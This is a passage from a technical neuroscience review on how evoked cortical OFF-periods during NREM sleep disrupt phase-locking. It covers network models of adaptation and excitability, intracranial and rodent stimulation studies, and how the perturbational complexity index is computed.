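| 1 | 30 mV/s | 0% of windows | 0% of windows | Wakefulness |
| 2 | 40 mV/s | 6% | 76% | Intermediate NREM sleep (stage N2) |
| 3 | 45 mV/s | 76% | 100% | Deep NREM sleep (stage N3) |
| 4 | 57.5 mV/s | 100% | 100% | Anesthesia |
| 5 | 90 mV/s | 100% | 100% | Burst suppression |

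In Case 1, the network fires steadily and returns to steady firing after the stimulus. In Case 3, it fires most of the time but falls silent every few seconds. In Case 4, firing and silence alternate regularly. In Case 5, long silences separate short periods of activity. This resembles burst suppression, an EEG pattern of very deep anesthesia in which bursts of activity interrupt a nearly flat signal.

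Case 2 shows why a stimulus can reveal OFF-periods that a recording of spontaneous activity would miss. Without stimulation, the network produces an OFF-period only about once in 16 seconds, so most short recordings would look like wakefulness. (At that rate, about 12% of the windows should contain an OFF-period. Only 6% do, but that is just three windows.) Yet 76% of the stimuli trigger an OFF-period, far more than would coincide with a stimulus by chance.

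The network in Case 2 can sustain steady firing despite the fatigue this firing produces. A stimulus makes many excitatory neurons fire at once, and the extra spikes raise fatigue too high for the network to sustain its firing. Firing collapses, fatigue decays during the silence, and steady firing returns. Random fluctuations can also trigger this collapse, but in a network of several thousand neurons they are rarely large enough.

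Cattani and colleagues chose the stimulus strength so that it would never evoke an OFF-period in Case 1 and always evoke one in Case 3. The 0% and 100% in these two rows are therefore calibration targets rather than findings, and the 76% in between would change with a stronger or weaker stimulus. More generally, evoked OFF-periods are much more common than spontaneous ones in about 10% of the combinations of adaptation and excitation that the researchers examined. These combinations lie around the border between steady firing and slow oscillation. At very high levels of excitation, about 84% of the stimuli evoked OFF-periods although none occurred spontaneously.

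Reducing excitation has a similar effect to raising adaptation. With adaptation fixed at 42.5 mV/s, evoked OFF-periods were 8 percentage points more frequent than spontaneous ones when each excitatory neuron had 3,342.5 external sources. With 3,320 sources, the difference was 46 points. With 3,248.75, it fell to 14, and the simulated activity resembled the deeper cases of the first series.

The researchers expect adaptation to matter more than excitation because the border between the regimes is nearly flat when they plot adaptation on the vertical axis and excitation on the horizontal one. But the slope depends on the scales of the axes, and their plot covers a fivefold range of adaptation, from 20 to 100 mV/s, and only about a 5% range of excitation. In relative terms, the model is very sensitive to excitation, since removing less than 1% of the external sources raised the difference from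 8 to 46 points. Which matters more in a real cortex depends on how much each changes there.

### Two connected networks

An OFF-period in one network does not explain why distant areas stop interacting. Cattani and colleagues therefore connected two identical networks through their excitatory neurons. Signals take an average of 55 milliseconds to travel from the first network to the second and 50 milliseconds to travel back, so a round trip takes a little over 100 milliseconds. The researchers stimulated only the first network in 250 trials and analyzed the activity of the second.

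With an adaptation strength of 48 mV/s, the two networks kept exciting each other, and several waves of activity followed the stimulus with similar timing in every trial. With 78 mV/s, after a few waves, this mutual excitation ended in an OFF-period. The connections were the same in both simulations, so stronger adaptation was enough to end the excitation early.

These strengths are not directly comparable with those of the five cases. In the single network, 48 mV/s would produce frequent OFF-periods, but here each network receives additional excitation from the other, and all synapses of the same type have the same strength instead of varying at random. The researchers treat 48 mV/s as a counterpart of wakefulness and 78 mV/s as one of deep sleep or anesthesia. They did not map the regimes of the connected networks because this would have taken too much computation.

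To measure how long the stimulus controlled the timing of activity, they calculated the phase-locking factor (PLF), which they called intertrial coherence, and averaged it from 5 to 30 Hz. At high adaptation, power returned after the OFF-period but PLF did not. The second network was active again, but the phase of its activity differed from trial to trial.

In the model, the delay before firing resumes varies from one stimulus to the next because of two sources of randomness. One is the network's fatigue at the moment of the stimulus, which depends on how much its neurons have just fired. The other is the random fluctuation of its activity, which determines when it escapes from the silent state. Without this randomness, firing would resume after the same delay each time and PLF would rise again, so silence alone would not keep PLF low.

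Small differences in timing are enough to remove phase-locking. Suppose that a rhythm of frequency $f$ restarts in the same way after every OFF-period, but at times that are normally distributed with a standard deviation $s$. Its PLF is then

$$\mathrm{PLF}=e^{-(2\pi f s)^2/2}.$$

For a 10 Hz rhythm, a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds reduces PLF to 0.29, and one of 50 milliseconds reduces it to less than 0.01. At 20 Hz, 25 milliseconds reduces it to less than 0.01. OFF-periods last a few hundred milliseconds, so their length would have to be very consistent for fast activity to remain phase-locked after them.

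The analysis may slightly understate how long the influence of the stimulus lasts. The researchers counted PLF only where power was significantly higher than before the stimulus, to exclude meaningless phases measured during silence. This also excluded activity that was phase-locked but no stronger than usual.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no thalamus, although thalamic input affects the timing of OFF-periods in the living brain. It includes at most two pieces of cortex, whereas a magnetic pulse in a waking person activates many areas in sequence. Cattani and colleagues did not calculate PCI from their simulations, so their results link adaptation to the loss of phase-locking but not directly to low complexity.

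The model also cannot identify the biological source of the silence. The researchers modeled fatigue on potassium currents, but they point out that synaptic depression and slow inhibition by GABA lead to similar equations, so any of these processes could be responsible if the model fits a recording.

The calculated borders between the regimes did not match the simulated network at first, because the equations assume very many neurons, each with a very small effect. The researchers shifted the whole diagram by 310 external sources and 7 mV/s of adaptation to make it fit. The 310 sources are only about 9% of the excitation in the model, but twice the width of the plotted range. The five cases do not depend on this shift, because the percentages come from the simulations, but the equations alone did not predict where the borders would lie.

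The network also fires faster than real cortex. Cattani and colleagues counted an active period only when the firing rate exceeded 20 Hz. Jercog and colleagues measured an average rate of 3.7 Hz during active periods in anesthetized rats, and they consider even this an overestimate, because extracellular electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires less accumulates less fatigue, if fatigue depends on spikes as it does in the model.

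The comparison with human data is qualitative for a similar reason. The simulations produce the firing rate of a local population, whereas scalp EEG reflects the voltage over a large area. The simulated and recorded responses follow a similar sequence in sleep and after some brain injuries: a burst, a drop in fast activity, then unlocked activity.

### Random switching in anesthetized rats

Jercog and colleagues give adaptation a smaller role. They found that active and silent periods were irregular in rats under urethane, and concluded that random fluctuations cause the switches between them. Their model is bistable in the mathematical sense, meaning that without fluctuations it would stay active or silent indefinitely.

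They distinguish two ways in which a state can be temporary. A metastable state is stable even after adaptation has settled, so only a fluctuation can end it. A quasi-stable state is stable only while adaptation is held fixed, so adaptation eventually ends it unless a fluctuation does so first. In their model, the active and silent states can each be of either kind, and the data from the rats fit best when both are metastable. If only random fluctuations ended each period, with the same probability at every moment, the lengths would follow an exponential distribution, and their coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, would be 1. The rats had a CV of about 0.7 for both active and silent periods, so the lengths varied more than a regular rhythm would produce but less than pure chance would.

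The researchers attribute the difference to weak adaptation, which makes a switch less likely just after the previous one. The lengths of neighboring periods are correlated, which rules out a model without adaptation, because each period's length would then be independent of the last.

In this model, a silent network needs strong input to start firing again. When the researchers simulated 5,000 spiking neurons and gave each its own random input, that input did not restart a silent network unless they held the neurons unrealistically close to threshold. They therefore added "kicks", brief inputs that arrived two or three times per second on average and raised the voltage of many neurons at once by 10–15 mV. These could restart activity.

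The same kicks could also end an active period by causing a surge of inhibition that stopped the firing. In the model of Cattani and colleagues, evoked silence instead comes from a build-up of fatigue. The rats showed no such surge at the end of spontaneous active periods, so natural switches to silence probably have another cause. But Jercog and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation ended active periods and produced a surge of inhibition. Inhibition may therefore matter more for silence after a pulse than for spontaneous silence.

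### Excitability in natural sleep

Levenstein and colleagues analyzed 25 recordings from the frontal cortex of 11 rats that were sleeping naturally rather than anesthetized. Active periods in NREM sleep lasted 1.7 seconds on average, with a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1.1. Silent periods were shorter and much more regular, lasting 0.21 seconds with a CV of 0.38.

This asymmetry suggests that the active state is stable and the silent state is not. In a limit cycle, both periods should be regular, and with random switching between two stable states, both should be irregular. Here, fluctuations end the active periods at unpredictable times, but each silence ends by itself when adaptation has worn off. Such a system is called excitable. It has one stable state, but a large enough disturbance sends it on a long, stereotyped detour before it returns. A resting neuron is excitable in this sense,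 because a small input has little effect and a larger one triggers a full spike. In the sleeping cortex, by contrast, the stable state is active and the detour is a pause in firing.

To test this interpretation, Levenstein and colleagues simulated a network under many parameter settings and compared the distributions of its active and silent periods with those of the rats. The best match for each of the 25 recordings lay in the excitable regime. In the same model, stronger adaptation favored a limit cycle, and stronger excitation among the neurons favored two stable states. With more external drive than either of these regimes requires, the network became excitable with a stable active state.

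In a simple model with only excitatory neurons, a sudden loss of input triggers the silence. To explain how an excitatory pulse could silence the network, Levenstein and colleagues added inhibitory neurons. A brief excitatory input then recruited so much inhibition that the network crossed the boundary beyond which it no longer returns directly to steady firing. It fell silent and started firing again only after adaptation had decayed, so adaptation determined how long the silence lasted.

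In both this study and that of Cattani and colleagues, then, a network can fire steadily and still respond to a pulse with an OFF-period. Case 2 looks like an excitable system of this kind. The two models differ in what turns the initial burst into silence. If fast inhibition causes the silence, it should begin within tens of milliseconds, and blocking the inhibition should prevent it. If fatigue causes it, the silence should begin later and depend on how many spikes the excitatory neurons have fired. The delay that Rosanova and colleagues measured in sleeping volunteers fits fatigue better, but it marks only when the suppression became statistically significant, so some neurons may have stopped firing earlier.

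The results from sleeping and anesthetized rats also conflict less than they appear to. In a preliminary, unpublished analysis of rodents in slow-wave sleep, Jercog and colleagues found active periods with a CV of about 1 and silent periods of about 150 milliseconds with a CV of about 0.5. Their model reproduces this pattern when the active state is metastable and the silent state is quasi-stable, a regime that Levenstein and colleagues call excitable. The two groups therefore broadly agree about natural sleep and disagree mainly about which regime urethane produces and how closely it resembles sleep.

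Sanchez-Vives and colleagues emphasize rhythm more. They describe the alternation as nearly periodic and argue that random jumps between two states cannot account for its slow, regular pace without adaptation. Much of the evidence for regularity comes from slices and certain anesthetics. Jercog and colleagues cite a CV of 0.2–0.4 for mice under ketamine and describe the alternation in slices as clearly rhythmic. The same cortex may thus follow a limit cycle in one preparation and behave as an excitable system in another.

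### Telling the regimes apart

The models make different predictions about spontaneous activity and about silence after a pulse.

| | Limit cycle | Two stable states | Excitable, with a stable active state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fluctuations | Keeps alternating | Stays active or silent | Stays active |
| Active periods | Regular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Silent periods | Regular | Irregular | Regular |
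| Silence after a pulse | Comes earlier or later than it would have anyway | Lasts until a fluctuation ends it | Ends by itself after a similar time in each trial |

Nobody can remove the fluctuations from a living brain, so the lengths of active and silent periods have been the main evidence. Using them requires long recordings of spiking neurons and a stable brain state. If an animal drifts from light to deep sleep during a recording, its active periods will vary more than they do at any one depth. Jercog and colleagues checked for such drift by comparing each period with its neighbors, and Levenstein and colleagues analyzed lighter and deeper sleep separately.

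Irregularity in slow waves also has more than one possible cause. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues suggest that very regular waves come from local cortical circuits alone, while irregular ones may indicate a larger role for areas below the cortex. But regularity also varies in cortical slices, which receive no input from those areas. The slow oscillation in slices was most regular when the surrounding fluid contained 4 millimolar potassium, and less regular at both lower and higher concentrations. A change in regularity can therefore come from a change in excitability rather than a change in mechanism.

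Silences after a pulse would be a more direct test, because the experimenter knows when the disturbance occurred. One could repeat the same pulse many times, measure each OFF-period with electrodes inside the cortex, and check whether the lengths vary as much as those of spontaneous OFF-periods. In an excitable cortex, a stronger pulse should trigger OFF-periods more often without making them much longer. In a cortex with two stable states, evoked silences should vary as widely as spontaneous ones, and a second pulse during the silence could restart firing, which would then last until the next fluctuation stopped it. Slowing adaptation with a drug should lengthen the silences in an excitable cortex and both ON- and OFF-periods in a limit cycle, but it should have less effect if fluctuations end these periods.

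The dynamical regime may change over a single night. In the rats, active periods became shorter as sleep deepened, while silent periods stayed about the same length. In a few recordings, the deepest sleep fitted a limit cycle better than an excitable system. Levenstein and colleagues note that this deepest, most rhythmic stage takes up a larger share of sleep in humans than in rats, but they did not analyze human recordings. A pulse during deep sleep early in the night could therefore reach a cortex that is already alternating between active and silent periods by itself, whereas in lighter sleep it could interrupt firing that would otherwise have continued.

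## What silent periods do to evoked responses in sleep

Cortical neurons fire again after a brief OFF-period, so if silence explains why the sleeping cortex responds so simply, it must have an effect that continues after firing resumes. In simulations by Cattani and colleagues, activity resumed after the OFF-period but was no longer phase-locked to the stimulus. Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues (2015), in *Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep*, had already observed this loss of phase-locking in sleeping people, using electrodes inside the brain.

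Pigorini and colleagues had reason to doubt that spontaneous silences alone could disrupt communication between cortical areas. In cats, cortical neurons can spend most of deep NREM sleep in the up-state. In people, most slow waves involve only part of the cortex, so two areas will often be active at the same time. They therefore proposed that the input itself disrupts communication, because an area that receives a burst of activity from elsewhere responds, then falls silent and loses the effects of that input.

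### Single pulses through depth electrodes

The study included eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in their brains to find where the seizures began. Each electrode was 0.8 mm wide and carried up to 18 contacts, spaced 2 mm apart. In such patients, clinicians often send single electrical pulses through a pair of neighboring contacts to look for abnormally excitable tissue. In this study, they did so during both sleep and wakefulness because the seizures could occur at night.

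For each patient, Pigorini and colleagues compared 30 pulses of 5 mA in the evening, before lights out, with 30 pulses at the same site during deep NREM sleep (stage N3). The pulses came 1 to 5 seconds apart, and the other contacts, up to 189 in one patient, recorded the response. They subtracted the signals of neighboring contacts from each other to remove what both picked up from farther away. This leaves mostly the voltage of the tissue around the contacts, so the recordings are far more local than scalp EEG.

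The pulse did not reach measurably fewer places in sleep. When the researchers counted any response larger than 2 standard deviations of the baseline, nearly all contacts responded in both sleep and wakefulness. With a strict criterion of 14 standard deviations, about half did. The share tended to be slightly lower in sleep, but the difference was not significant at any threshold. The study had only eight patients, so it could have missed a small reduction, but a general failure of transmission would have been obvious.

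Results from patients with epilepsy may not apply to other people. Pigorini and colleagues left out contacts in the area where seizures began, in malformed tissue, and wherever they saw epileptic discharges. They also left out stimulation sites where the pulses evoked an epileptic response, but they could not remove the effects of the patients' medication. Using TMS, Rosanova and colleagues found similar evoked OFF-periods in healthy sleepers and none in healthy people who were awake, so neither epilepsy nor its treatment is necessary for the effect.

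Two other groups have used single pulses to study sleep in patients with epilepsy. *Sleep modulates cortical connectivity and excitability in humans* (Usami, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2015) examined 11 patients, with particular attention to the frontal lobe. *Sleep modulates effective connectivity* (Arbune, Popa and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 799 stimulations in 25 patients, comparing wakefulness with the lighter stage N2. It reports that sleep makes the brain more excitable whether or not the tissue is prone to seizures, and that it affects local and distant connections differently. These results make it still less likely that responses in sleep are simple because the cortex is unresponsive to input.

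### Silence and recovery

In wakefulness, a pulse evoked a series of waves that lasted about 500 milliseconds. In sleep, the same pulse evoked a simpler response with three parts.

| Part of the response in sleep | Voltage | Signal power |
|---|---|---|
| First 10–50 ms | Sharp peak | Rises across a wide range of frequencies |
| Peak at about 200 ms | Large deflection in the opposite direction | Falls below baseline above 20 Hz |
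| Afterwards | Smoother deflection in the first direction | Returns to about the waking level between 8 and 100 Hz |

The whole response closely resembled the patients' spontaneous slow waves in size and duration. The OFF-period in the second part could begin as early as 100 milliseconds after the pulse, and it occurred at every stimulation rate the researchers compared.

The silent period also occurred when the field potential just before the pulse looked like that of wakefulness, so the pulse could silence the cortex even when it was not already about to fall silent. An excitable network would behave this way.

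### Why the recovery of power matters

Pigorini and colleagues calculated the phase-locking factor (PLF) of activity between 8 and 100 Hz to find out how long the pulse controlled its timing. PLF remained significant until about 500 milliseconds after the pulse in wakefulness, but only until about 200 milliseconds in sleep.

Power recovered in the third part of the response but PLF did not, so the drop in PLF does not just reflect a quiet cortex. Each trial again contained alpha waves, beta waves and sleep spindles (short bursts of waves at about 12–15 Hz) of normal strength, but their peaks came at different times after each pulse. The pulse no longer determined the timing of this fast activity, which Pigorini and colleagues attribute to firing restarting at random times after a down-state.

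Power falls and recovers at similar delays after each pulse, so the pulse still affects roughly when the area is active, but it no longer controls the phase of activity above 8 Hz. PLF does not measure whether the pulse still affects which neurons fire, or how strongly.

The small number of pulses is another limitation. With 30 trials and a 5% significance level, random phases exceed a PLF of about

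$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln 0.05}{30}}\approx 0.32$$

only one time in twenty. Any phase-locking weaker than this would have counted as none, so a faint effect of the pulse could have persisted after 200 milliseconds. The same threshold applied in wakefulness, however, and there PLF stayed above it for more than twice as long.

The difference between wakefulness and sleep also depends on frequency. Sleep shortened phase-locking in the alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz) ranges, where it lasted about 500 milliseconds in wakefulness. In the gamma range, above 30 Hz, it lasted only about 70 milliseconds in both states, so the fast initial reaction to the pulse was much the same.

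### The timing of silence and of the loss

If silence ends the effect of the pulse, places that fall silent early should also lose phase-locking early. Pigorini and colleagues tested this by comparing contacts within each patient. They selected the half of the contacts with the strongest slow waves and measured when each contact's suppression of fast activity was deepest and when its PLF fell below significance. The two times were significantly correlated in all eight patients. Contacts with larger slow waves also showed stronger suppression, as would be expected from adaptation.

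Contacts compared within one patient share the same medication, the same night and, at least approximately, the same depth of sleep, so these factors cannot produce the correlation. The correlation also appeared in every patient, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the contacts differ in other ways, such as their distance from the stimulated site. A pulse takes longer to affect a distant area, so both the suppression and the end of phase-locking would tend to come later there, even if neither caused the other. The two measures are also not fully independent, because suppression lowers PLF while it lasts, whatever it does to the activity afterwards.

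The correlation fits the proposed explanation but does not show that activity would have remained phase-locked if the neurons had kept firing. Testing this would require preventing the silence while changing as little else as possible, or producing it in an awake brain. The second approach is feasible in animals. In *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025) imposed periods of firing and silence on the waking cortex, but they did so to study the functions of sleep.

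### Silence near the stimulated site

At a few contacts right next to the stimulated site in Pigorini's patients, the pulse evoked a slow wave and suppressed fast activity even in wakefulness, much as it did in sleep. Yet phase-locking at these contacts lasted until about 500 milliseconds after the pulse. An OFF-period is therefore not enough to end a pulse's effect on the site where the OFF-period occurs.

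Pigorini and colleagues suspect that the current itself caused this silence, since it is far stronger than anything neurons normally receive. They suggest that the rest of the network then restored the timing. By the time the local neurons fell silent, the effects of the pulse had already spread to other areas, which in wakefulness stayed active and phase-locked. When these areas sent signals back, the local activity became phase-locked again. In sleep, the other areas fall silent too, so they cannot restore the timing.

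The differences between frequencies give this idea some support. In an experiment on monkey visual cortex, signals travelling forward were mainly in the gamma range, and signals travelling back were in the alpha range. In the patients, sleep shortened phase-locking in the alpha and beta ranges but not in the gamma range, as it would if sleep mainly disrupted feedback. This inference depends, though, on the frequencies having the same roles throughout the human cortex as in the monkey's visual system.

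Another possible explanation, besides feedback, is that neurons near the electrode restart after a more regular delay in wakefulness. A 10 Hz rhythm would stay significantly phase-locked if the restart times had a standard deviation of less than about 24 milliseconds. Temporarily inactivating the distant areas in an awake animal could distinguish the two explanations. If feedback restores the timing, the inactivation should make the stimulated area lose its phase-locking after the silence.

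### Recordings of single neurons in rats and mice

Pigorini and colleagues inferred silence from the field potential because their electrodes did not record neuronal spikes. In 2023, Matias Cavelli, Rong Mao and colleagues published recordings that did include spikes, made in freely moving rats and mice. In the rats, a probe with closely spaced contacts along its length could record dozens of neurons across all layers of a cortical area. A second probe delivered about 100 electrical pulses each during wakefulness, NREM sleep and REM sleep.

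Six rats yielded enough neurons for an analysis of OFF-periods. For comparison, the researchers first measured spontaneous OFF-periods, which lasted 48 milliseconds on average in ordinary sleep and 97 milliseconds in the first two hours of sleep after the rats had been awake six hours longer than usual. In five of the six rats, pulses during NREM sleep made neurons stop firing for a similar time (62 milliseconds on average), and these evoked OFF-periods also looked much like spontaneous ones across the layers of the cortex.

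The pulses often silenced the cortex in the other states too, as an analysis of individual trials shows.

| | Wakefulness | NREM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses that evoked an OFF-period of at least 30 ms | 48% | 81% | 48% |
| Average length of the evoked silence | 39 ms | 80 ms | 37 ms |
| Firing after the silence | Rebounds above its earlier level | No such rebound | Rebounds above its earlier level |

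The values varied widely between animals, but the differences between NREM sleep and the other two states were statistically significant. Wakefulness and REM sleep did not differ from each other.

Phase-locking between 8 and 40 Hz followed the same pattern, lasting long in wakefulness and REM sleep and ending early in NREM sleep. PCI<sup>ST</sup>, a variant of PCI based on how often the response switches between states, was about half as high in NREM sleep as in either wakefulness or REM sleep, and recordings with longer phase-locking tended to have higher values. Being asleep is not enough to shorten phase-locking, because it lasted long in REM sleep even though a rat in that state is largely cut off from its surroundings, just as in NREM sleep.

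In the waking rats, as at the exceptional contacts in Pigorini's patients, silence near a strong stimulus did not prevent long phase-locking. Cavelli and colleagues suggest that a strong pulse can silence the cortex even in wakefulness by strongly activating Martinotti cells, a type of inhibitory interneuron. A strong sensory stimulus may do something similar. *Cortical activity upon awakening from sleep reveals consistent spatio-temporal gradients* reports that people waking from REM sleep showed a slow wave component only when a loud sound had woken them.

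The rebound may help explain why a short silence disrupts the evoked response less. In a few rats, Cavelli and colleagues also recorded from the thalamus. After a pulse in NREM sleep, thalamic neurons fell silent for less time than cortical neurons and resumed firing first. The researchers propose that this firing can set off further cortical activity, which is long and complex in wakefulness and REM sleep but brief and local in NREM sleep. They did not test this by blocking the thalamus.

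In mice, light stimulation of the cortex activated only the excitatory neurons. As in rats, pulses evoked OFF-periods in the parietal association cortex during NREM sleep but not wakefulness, and the response was less complex in NREM sleep. In the prefrontal cortex, however, pulses evoked long OFF-periods in all three states, and complexity did not fall in NREM sleep. If silence limits complexity, one would expect complexity to depend on the state only where silence does, as it did here. But the comparison rests on only a handful of recordings, and the two regions may differ in other ways.

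Comparing trials within the same state is a harder test of the link between silence and complexity. In mice in NREM sleep, a pulse evoked a shorter OFF-period if the neurons had been silent for more of the preceding half second, and the rats showed a similar trend. Adaptation would explain this, since it decays during silence. Yet complexity was the same however much silence came before the pulse. Cavelli and colleagues think the OFF-periods differed too little in length between these trials to affect the index. Their evidence for the link therefore comes mostly from comparing brain states, which also differ in acetylcholine and norepinephrine levels and in much else.

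### Dreams and dreamless periods in NREM sleep

The clinical protocol did not allow Pigorini and colleagues to wake their patients and ask about their experience, so they did not know whether the patients were having any when the pulses arrived. They chose the first deep sleep of the night because earlier studies had found that people woken from it report the least. Their study compares two stages of the sleep-wake cycle, and only the reports from those earlier studies connect it to consciousness.

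In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016) compared responses within NREM sleep according to what people reported when woken. People woken from NREM sleep describe an experience more than half of the time and clearly report having had none about a third of the time. The large change in physiology between waking and sleeping cannot explain a difference in responses between these cases.

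Six healthy volunteers slept in the laboratory for a total of 29 nights. The researchers applied TMS to the upper part of the parietal cortex near the midline, because activity in the back of the brain had distinguished dreaming from dreamless sleep in their earlier work. After each series of pulses, they woke the sleeper, up to 16 times a night, and asked what had been going through his mind. They discarded confused or uncertain answers and poor recordings, which left 187 of 244 awakenings. In 70 of these, the sleeper described an experience. In 39, he was sure he had experienced something but could not recall what, and in 78 he was sure he had experienced nothing. The researchers counted the first two groups as conscious.

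Nieminen and colleagues analyzed only the pulses from the last 30 seconds before each awakening. When the sleeper then reported no experience, the response had a larger negative deflection about 200 milliseconds after the pulse, more like a slow wave. Phase-locking in the alpha range was also shorter, with a median of 159 milliseconds, compared with 190 milliseconds before reports of an experience and 226 milliseconds in wakefulness. These durations are not directly comparable with Pigorini's, because Nieminen and colleagues measured the first moment at which phase-locking fell below significance, whereas Pigorini and colleagues measured the last moment at which it was significant.

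The differences are in the direction the silence hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is modest. The difference in alpha phase-locking had a one-tailed P value of 0.028, but the researchers tested four frequency ranges, and a standard correction would require a value below 0.0125. They found no difference in the beta range, where Pigorini and colleagues had seen phase-locking shorten in sleep. The researchers also raised the strength of the pulses for one volunteer after four nights, because his responses differed from the others', and analyzed only the later nights.

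Among awakenings with a dream report, longer reports tended to follow responses with a smaller deflection. The correlation was weak (r = 0.21), so deflection size accounts for about 4% of the variation in report length. As a control, the researchers repeated their analyses with pulses from 2 to 2.5 minutes before the awakenings, when brain state should have less to do with the report. None of the effects was significant. But the correlation with report length was still 0.15, not much lower than the 0.21 in the final 30 seconds, so the control is weak evidence that the relation is specific to the moments before waking.

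Nieminen and colleagues interpret the larger deflection as a sign of stronger cortical bistability because such waves accompanied a suppression of high-frequency activity in the intracranial recordings. They do not report this suppression in their own sleepers, so their study does not directly show that OFF-periods were more common or deeper before reports of no experience. They also could not calculate PCI, because they had at most 14 usable pulses per awakening.

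## How an interrupted response becomes a low index value

PCI compares the number of distinct patterns in the cortex's averaged response with the number in random data that has the same share of active entries. An OFF-period lowers the count because the accompanying slow wave is uniform and because most of the activity after the OFF-period disappears from the average.

### From the EEG to a grid of ones and zeros

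The calculation turns the averaged EEG response into a grid of ones and zeros, with one row per cortical source and one column per time point. Averaging preserves activity that takes the same course after every pulse and shrinks everything else as the number of trials grows. Casali and colleagues' worked example, from an awake volunteer with a PCI of 0.55, averages 150 trials at 60 electrodes.

The researchers estimate the currents in the cortex from the averaged voltages, using a simplified three-sphere model of the head that predicts how a current at any point on the cortex would appear at the electrodes. They estimate about 3,000 sources from only 60 electrodes, so many different distributions of current would fit the same recording. The method picks the one with the smallest overall current, after weighting the sources. The result is blurred, and neighboring sources tend to resemble each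 other. This is probably one reason PCI stays well below 1 even in wakefulness.

The researchers set a threshold for significant currents by resampling the recording from before the pulse many times to find how strong a current chance alone would produce. Only currents above that threshold become ones in the grid, so a huge slow wave looks the same there as a response just above the threshold.

Rosanova and colleagues used a sampling rate of about 363 samples per second, so 300 milliseconds give 109 columns, and the grid has roughly 327,000 entries. The researchers sort the rows by their number of ones because the order of the sources is arbitrary, and a jumbled order would make the grid look more complex than the response was.

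### Counting the patterns

The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts a string of digits into pieces. It extends each piece as long as the digits repeat a sequence that began earlier in the string, and ends the piece with the first digit that breaks the repetition. The number of pieces, $c$, is the string's complexity. Here are two strings of 16 digits, each with six ones.

| String | Pieces | Count | Normalized value |
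|---|---|---|---|
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 | 1.57 |
| 1111110000000000 | 1 · 111110 · 000000000 | 3 | 0.79 |

In the second string, the first 1 is new. The next five digits repeat it, and the first 0 ends the piece. The other nine zeros repeat that 0 until the string runs out. (The last piece counts even if the string ends before a new digit appears, as it does in both examples.)

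The normalized value is

$$\mathrm{PCI}=c\,\frac{\log_2 L}{L\,H},\qquad H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $L$ is the number of entries and $p$ is the share of ones. The source entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a single entry is if one knows only $p$. It is 1 when half of the entries are ones and 0 when all entries are the same. The expression $LH/\log_2 L$ is the number of pieces in a very long random string with that share of ones, so a PCI of 1 means that the grid is about as hard to compress as a random one. Both example strings have $p=6/16$ and $H=0.954$. Each piece therefore adds $4/(16\times0.954)=0.262$ to the value.

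The first string's value exceeds 1 because the string is so short. Pieces near the beginning of any string are short and numerous because there are few earlier digits to repeat. This has little effect on a long string, but the beginning makes up most of a 16-digit one. *Lempel-Ziv complexity reference* (2017) derives the same expression, for a related version of the algorithm, as a limit for very long strings. For 16 digits, the expression gives only 3.8 pieces.

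The short length also keeps the second value high, because any string of six ones and ten zeros has at least three pieces. A string of 6,000 ones followed by 10,000 zeros also has three pieces, but its normalized value is about 0.003.

The PCI algorithm works through the grid column by column. According to D'Andola and colleagues, it keeps track of the patterns in earlier columns. A column that resembles an earlier one therefore adds little to the count.

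Dividing by $H$ keeps the value from depending mainly on how much of the grid is active, but it makes the index unreliable when almost nothing is active. A string of 327,000 entries with a single 1 somewhere in the middle would have three pieces and a normalized value of about 2.8. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI is reliable only if the pulse evokes a significant response, which it may not do if the coil is over damaged cortex. Sleep does not usually cause this problem, because the sleeping cortex responds strongly at first.

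### How an OFF-period removes patterns

When many areas fall silent together, they produce nearly the same slow wave, so their rows in the grid are nearly identical. If half of the sources duplicate the other half, the duplicates hardly increase the number of pieces but double $L$, so PCI is only slightly more than half of what it would be without them.

The wave also keeps the voltage far from its baseline for a few hundred milliseconds, even though the neurons are silent, so the affected sources are marked 1 throughout. Successive columns look the same and form a block, like the run of ones in the second string. Small fluctuations on top of the wave do not show up in the grid because they don't bring the current below the threshold. The strong pulse in Casali's sleeping volunteer produced such a block.

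Averaging removes most of the activity that resumes after the silence. If a rhythm has the same amplitude in every trial, its amplitude in the average is the single-trial amplitude multiplied by the phase-locking factor (PLF). With 200 trials and random phases, the PLF is about 0.06, so a 5-microvolt rhythm leaves about 0.3 microvolts in the average. The pre-pulse average contains a similar residue, so the threshold is high enough to exclude most of what remains, and those entries become zeros. This happens even if the activity in each trial is as strong and varied as in wakefulness.

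These zeros lower PCI by less than one might expect, because they also reduce $H$. Suppose that a waking response adds patterns at a steady rate for 300 milliseconds, with a share $p$ of its entries active, and that an OFF-period then turns everything after the first fraction $f$ into zeros. The count falls to $f$ times its previous value and the share of ones falls to $fp$, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{PCI}_{\text{interrupted}}}{\mathrm{PCI}_{\text{full}}}\approx\frac{f\,H(p)}{H(fp)}.$$

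If 30% of the entries are active and the response ends after 100 milliseconds, PCI falls to 63% of its full value rather than to a third. The waking mean in the 2013 study, 0.55, would become about 0.34. It would become 0.41 with 10% of the entries active and 0.28 with 50%. Casali and colleagues measured a mean of 0.23 in sleep and anesthesia. On these assumptions, an early end to the response explains much but not all of the drop. The uniformity of the slow wave could account for the rest.

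Casali and colleagues average the responses so that the index includes only activity that the pulse reliably causes, and excludes muscle activity, noise and patterns that unconnected areas produce independently. However, averaging also loses activity that the pulse triggers at a different delay each time.

### When complexity stops growing

The same calculation can show when the response stops becoming more complex. The running value is

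$$\mathrm{PCI}(t)=c(t)\,\frac{\log_2 L}{L\,H},$$

where $c(t)$ is the number of pieces found up to time $t$. $L$ and $H$ still refer to the whole grid, so the curve can only rise or stay level, and it ends at the ordinary PCI. It becomes level when the new columns contain nothing but patterns that have already occurred.

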